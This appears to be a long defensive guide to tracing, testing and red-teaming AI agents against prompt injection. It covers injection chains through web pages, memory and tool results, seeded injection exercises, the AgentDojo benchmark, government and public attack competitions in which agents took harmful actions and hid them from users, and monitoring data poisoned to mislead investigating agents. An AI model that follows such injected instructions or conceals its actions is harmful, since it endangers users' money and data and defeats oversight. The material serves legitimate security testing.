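Removing text from a prompt can fail to undo its effects, because the server that runs the model may store calculations from earlier text to avoid repeating them. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these stored calculations changed a protected decision after the harness had removed the text from the prompt. An investigator who looked only at the prompt would have found no trace of the cause. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

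Shah and Kathrotia show how the records fit together with an example that spans two sessions.

1. An agent reads a web page that contains an injected instruction.
2. The page is so long that the harness condenses the conversation and loses one of the user's restrictions.
3. The agent saves some of the page to its long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the agent loads that memory and takes a prohibited action.
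5. The harness restores the files, but the model's server keeps its state from the session.

A list of tool calls would show the prohibited action but not why it happened. The fuller records let an investigator trace the action back to the memory and then to the web page. They also show where the restriction disappeared and that the recovery was incomplete.

The test used 240 runs. Half were harmless and half contained planted faults of six kinds, such as a reused approval or a restriction left out of a summary.

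| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry version flagged many harmless runs because it had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked suspicious. Lineage fields, which link inputs to outputs, mattered most for finding the faulty step. Without them, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

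These results are good evidence that ordinary traces omit important fields. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in a real incident, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault their records were designed to reveal and have not yet tested the system on live production agents.

### Which input influenced an action

Dana's trace shows that the agent read the invoice before it paid, but this order alone doesn't prove that the invoice influenced the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on this problem and distinguishes a log, which records what happened, from a graph of what depended on what. The links in such a graph come from three kinds of evidence.

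Instrumented links come directly from the software. For example, the harness can record exactly what was in the prompt when the model chose an action, but many of those inputs may have had no effect on the choice. FIDES assumes that they all did, which is suitable for blocking actions but too broad for finding a cause.

Inferred links depend on a later judgement by a person or software. To test whether the invoice influenced the payment, an investigator can rerun the step without the invoice in the prompt. If the agent still pays the same amount to the same account, the invoice was probably not necessary for the payment. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the investigator should repeat the test several times. The replay must use recorded tool results or a test system; otherwise, it might pay Northwind again.

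Even repeated tests can mislead. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing only one may not change what the agent does, even though it would not have acted if both were missing. Wang and colleagues note that one run can have several defensible graphs, partly because reviewers disagree about whether an unnecessary input counts as a cause. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to action.

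Inferring the cause from the log alone is less reliable. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Newer methods do better, but an investigator should still treat an inferred cause as a lead to check.

Recording every token in more detail would not solve this, because logs cannot show what the agent would have done without a given input. Wang and colleagues recommend spending the money on the ability to replay runs instead. This is sensible for payments and production changes, but replaying a long run to test every possible influence would be expensive.

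Declared links come from the agent's own account of its reasons and are the weakest kind. A model can cite a document it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. If the invoice agent writes "I checked the supplier register", line 3 of the trace is much better evidence of the check than that statement. The agent's account may still suggest where to look, so it is worth keeping if the trace marks it as the agent's statement.

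An investigator also has to ask separately what led to an action and whether the evidence supported it. For example, a false memory can cause a payment without justifying it.

### Private data and volume

An agent's prompts may contain salaries, medical details or customers' letters, and a full trace copies them into another system. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of its conventions, requires tools that capture prompts to offer a way to turn capture off, because of privacy and data volume. The later agent conventions exclude message content unless someone opts in.

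When content recording is switched off, an investigator can see that the agent read an email but not what the email said. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers and hashes in the main trace and the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access. The hashes should use a secret key, because otherwise someone who obtained the trace could hash likely account numbers until one matched.

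Deleting the full text on a fixed schedule can also break the lineage. Shah and Kathrotia say that if an agent saves a memory from a conversation, the company must keep the relevant part of that conversation for as long as the memory exists. A company that has promised to delete the conversation after 30 days should therefore delete or rebuild the memory at the same time.

The identifiers take up little space. Records in Shah and Kathrotia's test averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, though a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Screenshots are much larger and can bring the same run to hundreds of megabytes or more. Companies can save storage by keeping only a sample of routine reads, but they should keep every payment, deletion and release, because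 nobody knows in advance which one an investigator will need.

### Altered and missing records

If an agent can edit its own log, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to erase the evidence. The harness should therefore write the records to a store that the agent cannot change. It can also include a hash of the previous record in each new one, so that changing an old record causes a hash mismatch. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder, a system of this kind, detected edited, deleted and reordered records in simulated workloads.

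A hash chain doesn't protect against an administrator who can rewrite the whole log and calculate new hashes. Agent Flight Recorder can publish a summary hash on a public ledger, which would reveal such a change. Few companies need this for every agent, but a copy held by a separate team is a reasonable precaution for payments. Wang and colleagues found no reported tamper protection in the agent monitoring systems they reviewed.

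An attacker can also plant false evidence without altering the log, by writing a fake record from a trusted source into a document. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each result to a call that the harness had made and ignoring any claims in the text about its source.

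Hashes cannot reveal events that were never recorded. A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses changes the agent makes to local files. A trace can also show a single tool call for a shell command that starts a program performing many actions. Companies can reduce these gaps by blocking network routes around the gateway and comparing the trace with records from the systems the agent used. If the payment system lists a payment that appears in no trace, the agent or somebody using its credential has bypassed the gateway.

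### Using a trace during an incident

Suppose line 5 of Dana's trace had shown a payment to an account number from a fraudulent email. OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The security team would first use the task number to stop the run.

Stopping the run does not cancel tokens that other services already hold, so the team must revoke those separately and then check each destination in the trace for work still under way. This is much quicker if the trace records an identifier for the credential used in each call, but not the credential itself.

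The team can then search other traces for the hash of the fraudulent email to find which other agents read it and whether any saved it to memory. Exact hashes don't match reworded copies, so the team should also search by sender and account number. OpenAI recommends judging an incident's severity by what changed, what remains active and whether other agents may be exposed.

Agents can help with an investigation by reading thousands of records much faster than people can. But the records may contain the attacker's text, so the investigating agent can be fooled too. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which false entries in monitoring data led agents to compromise the computer systems they were managing. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks.

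OpenAI recommends letting agents carry out only narrow containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or unclear cases to human responders. It also recommends running drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy. Such drills can show whether the team is able to trace a suspicious payment to the right task, credential and destination in time to act.

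## Provenance tests in continuous integration

Tests in continuous integration (CI) can run every time somebody changes an agent, whereas response drills take up people's time, so a company can hold only a few a year. "Provenance test" can mean a content test or a build test. A content test checks that text from an untrusted source cannot reach a consequential action, such as a payment. A build test checks that a piece of software came from the expected source code and build system.

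Cline needed both a build test and a content test. Its issue agent would have passed a build test because the maintainers had set it up themselves, and a content test would have missed version 2.3.0 because somebody published it directly with a stolen token.

### Following a marker through two agents

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique random code in each injection and searched every tool call for it. The study covers 950 runs with five models. Of these, 764 were for testing injections in web pages, stored memories or tool responses, including 256 clean runs for comparison. The other 186 mainly used PDF documents.

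In one scenario, an agent reads a web page and saves a summary to shared memory. A second agent reads the summary and sends a report. The table shows how often the marker reached each stage with no added defence.

| Model | Runs | First agent reads it | Saved in the summary | Second agent reads it | In an outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
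| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores. The stages show that the first Claude agent left the injection out of its summary, so the second agent never had to resist it, whereas a pass-or-fail test would show only that the Claude agents passed.

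Wang then paired different models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, the marker reached an outgoing message in two of three runs. Three runs are very weak evidence, but the result is a good reason to test the second agent separately. Otherwise, a team could replace the first agent with a cheaper model and expose a weakness in the unchanged second agent.

A pass can also mean that the test did not work. GPT-5-mini sent no marked messages in the PDF tests, but the first stage shows that it did not open a PDF in any of its 18 runs.

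Results also depended on where the injection entered. DeepSeek sent no marked messages in 24 runs with a poisoned memory but sent them in all eight runs with a poisoned tool response, so testing only memory would have missed the failure.

Wang also tried three simple defences, separately and together, and none stopped the web-page or tool-response injections against GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek. Wang attributes this to each defence checking the wrong place. For example, one scanned the agent's outgoing queries, while the injections arrived in the results. This does not explain why a keyword filter on saved memories failed against web pages but let no marked message out in 12 PDF runs, although both routes pass through the same saving step.

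The marker is also an imperfect measure. An agent that refuses an instruction but quotes the marker in a message would count as compromised. Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such mistakes, but the results for undefended agents include 49 compromised runs, so not all of them were checked. A marker test would also miss an agent that follows the instruction but drops the marker when it rewords the text. A test should therefore check each message's recipient as well as its contents.

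### A content test for the invoice agent

Suppose a team wants to test whether an emailed invoice can change where Dana's agent sends money. The supplier register lists Northwind's account number as ending in 4417.

1. The team writes a fake Northwind invoice for €1,200 with a different, made-up account number. That number is the marker. Some versions of the invoice also contain a harmless instruction to use it.
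2. CI starts the agent with its usual model, prompt and policies, but replaces the email, payment and ledger tools with simulated ones. Each simulated tool records the call and returns a believable result, such as a payment number, without doing anything else.
3. The agent works until it finishes or reaches a time limit. In some of Wang's DeepSeek runs, the agent completed the user's whole task before sending the unauthorised message, up to 12 steps after reading the injection.
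4. CI checks the recorded calls. The test passes if the agent made exactly one payment, of €1,200 to the account ending 4417, and sent nothing to an unexpected recipient.

The last condition requires the right payment because an agent that did nothing would otherwise pass. CI should also record calls that the policy blocked. If the model requests a payment to the marked account and the policy blocks it, the control has worked, but the team still needs to know that the injection affected the model.

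The test result should not depend on the agent's final message. joe-b-security's *Creating Custom Security Evaluation Harnesses for Agent Systems* describes a customer support system in which an injected ticket leads the agent to change the email address on somebody else's account. The agent replies only that it is processing the request, but the tool calls show that nobody verified the caller before the address changed. Compromised agents in Wang's study often sent the report the user wanted as well as the unauthorised one, so a test that checked only whether the requested report had arrived would have missed the problem.

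joe-b-security chooses which calls to watch by working out how untrusted text could reach a harmful action in that particular system. This is more work than running a general benchmark, but a benchmark does not know that an invoice must never supply an account number.

A team can test an enforced rule without a model. CI sends the policy engine a fixed payment request whose account number is labelled untrusted, as in FIDES, and the test passes if the engine refuses the request. This is quick, incurs no model fees and gives the same result every time. It does not check whether the harness attaches the right label, so the team also needs the full test.

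Simulated tools can differ from real ones. If a simulated payment tool always succeeds, the tests won't show whether the agent pays twice after a lost acknowledgement, so in some tests the tool should return an error or time out. The team should also block the test machine's network access, in case the agent finds a way around the simulated tools.

### Setting a threshold

A single test run can mislead. GPT-5-mini let the marker through in three of Wang's 20 runs of one scenario, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

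When a test sends fixed requests to an enforced rule, one failure is a bug and should block the change. For tests that involve a model, the team should decide in advance how many runs to make and how many failures to accept. The table shows how often an agent would pass under three possible acceptance rules, assuming the runs are independent.

| How often the agent really fails | One run, no failures | 20 runs, no failures | 100 runs, at most two failures |
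|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 12% |
| 15% | 85% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

Suppose the team accepts a 1% failure rate but not 5%. A single run is almost useless because it would pass nearly every version at either rate. Requiring 20 runs without a failure would block about one in five versions with a 1% failure rate and still pass about a third of those with a 5% rate. Allowing up to two failures in 100 runs makes both errors less common but takes five times as many runs. A team could use 20 runs for small changes and 100 for a new model or a release.

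A few failures are acceptable only if each one is a forbidden call that the model requested and an enforced rule blocked. If the call would have gone through, the team should accept no failures and add an enforced rule, because even 100 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 1% or 2%.

Each stage needs its own threshold. Suppose an update raises the share of summaries containing the marker from zero to 15%, while the payment rule still blocks every bad payment. The final result is unchanged, but the company now relies on one control instead of two.

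Teams should also turn off automatic retries for these tests. Many CI systems can rerun a failed test and accept a later pass, which helps when a network connection drops. But with three tries, an agent that fails half the time would pass 87.5% of the time.

### Signed build records and trusted publishing

Build tests usually rely on a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how software was built. On npm, these records come with trusted publishing, the system Cline moved its releases to. *Trusted publishers* (npm) and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describe the process for GitHub.

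1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies both.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow publishes the package, and npm adds the signed build record automatically.

npm does not produce these records for private repositories or for packages built on CircleCI, one of the three build services it supports. A missing record is therefore not proof of tampering. It is suspicious when earlier versions had one, as with Cline 2.3.0.

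Older tokens can still work after a maintainer turns on trusted publishing, as Cline found. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would accept new versions only from the authorised workflow, so a maintainer who relied on it could easily have left an old token active.

A company can check several things before it accepts a new version of a package.

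| Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| The version has a build record, if earlier ones did | A release made with a stolen token |
| The signature is valid and the record matches the downloaded file | A file that somebody changed after the build |
| The record names the expected repository and workflow | A build from somewhere else |
| The repository's permanent ID is the expected one | A build by somebody who has taken over an old repository name |

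None of these checks shows that the code is safe. If an attacker gets malicious code into the right repository or takes control of the right workflow, the provenance record will still be correct. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company CloudSEK linked an attack campaign to a compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance. Build tests should therefore accompany code review and a short wait before installing new versions.

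### The npm flaw reported in October 2026

A record can also be valid because the registry matched the wrong identity. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the repository is moved or renamed. GitHub includes this number in the tokens it issues to workflows, but npm compared only the name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, somebody else could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package without stealing a credential.

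Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. It demonstrated the flaw on a package of its own. Zorz explains that the resulting release carried a valid build record naming the attacker's repository. The release's signature was genuine even though npm had authorised the wrong party.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that a package was exposed only if the repository had never published a version of it to npm. This narrower account is probably right, because it matches a statement by Golan Myers, a Bloom researcher. If so, most packages already using trusted publishing were safe. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

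The risk was already known. Guidance last updated in May 2025 by Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns that names can pass to new owners and advises registries to look up and store permanent IDs when a maintainer sets up trusted publishing. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) added permanent IDs to the default identity claim in its tokens for new repositories, because the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access to the old owner's cloud resources. GitHub, which owns npm, had therefore fixed a similar problem elsewhere before Bloom reported this one on 6 June.

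GitHub announced the npm fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after two days unless the workflow publishes successfully. According to npm's documentation, the first successful publish ties the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity". This is a large improvement but weaker than Larson's advice, because npm does not verify the configuration when the maintainer saves it and may still rely on a name instead of a permanent ID for up to two days. GitHub's statement to Zorz also does not make clear whether npm tied older configurations to permanent IDs.

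npm now also rejects publishing tokens from workflows that start when somebody comments on an issue. This is useful because strangers can write comments on public projects. It would not have protected Cline's nightly workflow, which an attacker could influence through the shared cache.

A company that writes its own build test should check that the test can fail. One test case should be a correctly signed record from a repository with the right name but the wrong ID. A company that tries only valid records and records with broken signatures could make npm's mistake without noticing.

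These checks need to be automatic because agents now install many packages themselves. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and almost 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

npm has also reduced what a bad package can do during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that version 12 will not run installation scripts from a project's dependencies unless the project allows them. Malicious code elsewhere in a package can still run when a program uses it.

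### Checks when a workflow is compiled

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs several kinds of checks before an agent starts. Its compiler stops if it finds a violation in the maintainer's file.

- **Settings.** The compiler rejects unknown fields and values of the wrong type.
- **Expressions.** These are placeholders that GitHub fills in when the workflow runs. The compiler permits only those on an approved list and none that contain secrets.
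- **Components.** The compiler replaces version labels for reusable components with the hash of an exact version, so that nobody can later change what a label points to.
- **Strict mode.** This forbids write permissions for the agent and wildcard domains, and requires explicit network settings.

Maintainers can also turn on three outside scanners, which look for errors in the workflow, ways to gain extra permissions and risky components.

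Pinning a component to a hash is a simple and effective provenance check, but it also keeps any flaw already in that version, so somebody still has to review updates.

GitHub acknowledges that these checks do not constrain what the agent does when it runs. The workflow in Noma's GitLost test must have compiled, although it could read private repositories and post public comments. Each permission was valid by itself. A content test that placed a marker in a private file and simulated the comment tool could have revealed the leak if it included a request similar to Noma's.

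### Which changes should trigger the tests

OpenAI recommends a new security review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. CI can apply the same idea to smaller changes.

| Change | Why an old result may no longer hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It may resist injections less well or stop using a tool | All content tests, with the larger number of runs |
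| Prompt | New wording may weaken an instruction or give outside text more influence | Content tests for the affected tasks |
| Tool | A new action or input may give untrusted text another way out | Fixed requests to the policy engine, content tests using that tool and build tests on its software |
| Policy | A looser rule may allow a call that the old rule blocked | Fixed requests for every rule, then content tests for the actions affected |
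| Data source | The agent may trust text from the new source more than text from existing ones | Content tests with the marker in that source |

Tests that use fixed requests are fast and inexpensive enough to run after every change. Running the full set each time would be simpler, but model fees and waiting time would encourage developers to skip tests.

CI normally runs when someone changes a file in the repository, but some relevant changes happen outside it. An outside MCP server can change a tool description, an administrator can connect a new mailbox, and a model provider can update the model behind an unchanged name. Wang could specify a dated version of GPT-4o-mini but used DeepSeek under the general name `deepseek-chat`.

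Teams should use dated model versions where they can, and keep tool definitions and the list of data sources in the repository so that changing them starts the tests. A nightly run can catch some of the changes that don't start the tests, and the hash checks that Invariant Labs recommends can block a changed tool before the next run.

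## Seeded injection exercises and what their results mean

Content tests in CI use simulated tools, so they can't show whether a company's real labels, credentials and approval screens work together. In a seeded injection exercise, the security team plants a harmless instruction in the company's own content and lets the agent find it during ordinary work. These exercises are fairly simple to run, but a result such as "no successes in 40 runs" is harder to interpret.

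### Running an exercise

Suppose a company's agent answers support tickets, and it can look up customer records and send email.

1. The team chooses a consequence to test, in this case a customer's record leaving the company. It creates a fictitious customer and an outside mailbox that only the team can open.
2. Someone on the team submits a ticket through the public form, from an ordinary outside account. The ticket asks for the fictitious record to go to that mailbox. If the team inserted the ticket directly into the database, the system might label it as trusted.
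3. The agent handles the ticket along with the day's other work. The people who approve outgoing messages do their jobs as usual, but one person on duty knows about the exercise and can stop it.
4. The team uses the session trace to record whether the agent read the ticket, whether it requested the message and which control, if any, stopped it.
5. The team fixes what failed and repeats the exercise, first with the same ticket and then with different wording and in other places the agent reads, such as attachments.

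Even if every control fails, the only data sent is a fictitious record, and it goes to a mailbox the company owns. Afterwards, the team should delete the ticket and check whether the agent saved any of it to memory. Starting on a copy of the system is safest, but copies often have different permissions, so the team should also do a few runs on the live system.

| What happened | What the team learns | What to do next |
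|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the ticket | Nothing about its resistance | Put the request somewhere the agent does read |
| It read the ticket and ignored the request | The model resisted this wording, but the controls had nothing to stop | Submit the forbidden call directly to test the controls |
| It requested the message and a control blocked it | The control works for this call | Try other recipients and other tools |
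| It requested the message and the message went out | No control covers this route | Add an enforced rule and repeat |

The team should report attempts and completed effects separately. Suppose the agent requests the forbidden message in six of 40 runs and the policy engine blocks five of those requests. The attempt rate is 15% and the completion rate is 2.5%. A more resistant model might reduce both figures to zero, but the gap in the policy would remain, and a later attack that gets past the model could exploit it.

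### AgentDojo

Researchers use much the same arrangement in simulation. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that has since been used to test FIDES, CaMeL and many other defences. It has four simulated environments, each with its own tools and invented data. A user task is something an honest user wants, such as a summary of the day's appointments, and an injection task is something an attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

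| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark measures usefulness in two ways. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The benchmark measures security by the attack success rate, which is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Utility under attack and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both tasks.

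Ordinary code determines each outcome, mainly by inspecting the simulated accounts after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

A security score means little without the usefulness scores. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) recalculates AgentDojo's published results for GPT-4o with several older defences. On 76 user tasks with no defence, attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time, and the agent completed 67.1% of tasks when nobody attacked. A classifier that looks for injections reduced attack success to 7.9%, but it also reduced task completion without attacks to 42.1%. A filter that removes unneeded tools before the run reduced attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks without attacks.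 The two defences are almost equal on security, but the classifier makes the agent much less useful. The filter may do less well elsewhere, as a similar one did in the tests of Progent.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model wasn't capable of completing the attacker's task. In 2024, attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models, because weaker ones often tried to follow the injected instructions and failed.

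Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks, because they did not want it to become a fixed test. They warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one attack but is still weak.

### The US government's tests of January 2025

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, soon produced a clear example of the problem. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

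CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Because the test tasks were separate, tailoring the attack text to particular tasks could not alone explain this result. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model had learned to resist known attacks, but one could not tell from the 11% figure how narrow that resistance was.

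CAISI also measured the effect of repetition. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

That average covered very different dangers. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious program, which had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. Mass file theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that a company should still take it seriously because the damage would be so great. These differences are a good reason to choose the consequence first in a seeded exercise and report the results for each consequence separately.

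Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Developing attacks on some tasks and testing them on others is still a good method.

### The public competition

A larger group of attackers took part in a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

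In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. The table shows the success rates for five of the 13 models, including those with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2, with thinking | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
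| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

These figures are lower than the rate of harmful actions because they count only attempts in which the agent also hid what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the other criteria. The 16% is the more relevant figure for a company that wants to prevent bad payments, because the money is lost whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

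The average also doesn't show how many scenarios had a weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in one attempt in 200, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Scores on a hard science exam did not reliably predict resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

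The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro that was not in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of them.

An attack's success rate depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. For safety, Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. A company that tries this public set on an agent running a closed commercial model should therefore expect almost none of the attacks to succeed, and will learn very little about the agent's security from that result.

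The competition's conditions made attacks easier than they would usually be against a working agent. Unlike most real attackers, those in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to turn off filters that normally sit around the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That bound seems too low, because the rates average over everybody's attempts, including clumsy ones, and a skilled attacker who used only the best methods would do better than average. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

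Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses. The bounty should be more informative for companies, because an attack has to get past both the model and the software around it.

### Figures for current models

Developers publish more recent results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, in place of one that Claude models had nearly saturated. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 come from an August update to the model's card, which TechRepublic describes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

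| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's tests | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's tests | 2.94% |
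| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's tests | 0.21% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's September card. The earlier score in that card matches GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate, so OpenAI probably used the same tests for both models. If so, within weeks attacks became about 18 times less likely to succeed. Anthropic also released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

The results in this table aren't comparable enough to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. VentureBeat points out that one developer may report attack success against an attacker who adapts, while another reports resistance to known attacks. Even one model's results can vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 0.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts before safeguards were applied.

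Results on other tests are less encouraging than those in the system cards. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs according to a language-model judge, or 15.4% according to fixed checks, with substantial variation between tasks. The two averages differ by about four points only because the same runs were scored in different ways, so a company should keep its scoring method fixed when comparing results over time.

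*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models in one application that produces compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5 and 83.8% to 89.7% of the time against three small open models. Four kinds of attack worked on Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked far more often. The source documents were synthetic, and the application is unusual. But most companies also use a good model in an application that the model's developer never tested, so a system card can help them choose a model but can't replace an exercise on the finished system.

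### When a fixed test finds nothing

Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapted their methods could get past defences that had reportedly stopped every attack in fixed tests.

Shavit's paper, published in November 2026, seems to point the other way. Shavit designed a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a plan, and wanted to test it on a live agent. The pilot used GPT-5.2 on ten AgentDojo user tasks, each paired with two injection tasks. The injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it, even without a defence.

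The two findings are compatible. Shavit used a standard AgentDojo attack from 2024, which had compromised GPT-4o in 300 of 629 runs. The pilot is good evidence that GPT-5.2 resists this old attack much better than GPT-4o did, but it provides no evidence about an attack written for GPT-5.2. CAISI's rise in attack success from 11% to 81% shows how different the results of such an attack can be.

A fixed test is saturated when nearly every system gets the best possible score. It still takes little effort to run and can catch important declines, such as when an agent that had resisted every attack starts to fail after a change of model or prompt. Many attackers only copy old attacks from the internet, and those attacks will probably fail against an agent with a clean score.

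A saturated test, in which every attack already fails against the undefended agent, can't show whether a defence helps. Shavit therefore did not test the defended agent. A less careful vendor might have run the test anyway and advertised an attack success rate of zero, although the agent would have scored the same without the product. Readers need the undefended score to judge such a claim.

The team can get useful results again by submitting the forbidden calls directly, as it does in CI. It can also run the same harness with an older model that follows injected instructions more often to see what the other controls catch.

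To learn about the model itself, testers have to develop new attacks and adapt them to its responses. Skilled people can do this, as in the government tests, and so can software such as GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Adaptive testing costs more than replaying a list of old attacks, and its results depend on the attacker's skill, so an attacker who fails to break the agent may only have lacked skill. It is worth the money for an agent that can make payments or publish software. For one that summarises public web pages and cannot send anything out, the old list is probably enough.

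### The arithmetic of rare successes

Suppose a team runs 40 exercises and the agent never takes the bait. If each run is independent and the attack really succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

If no injection succeeds in 40 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. It could also be much lower, or even zero.

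| Runs without a success | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

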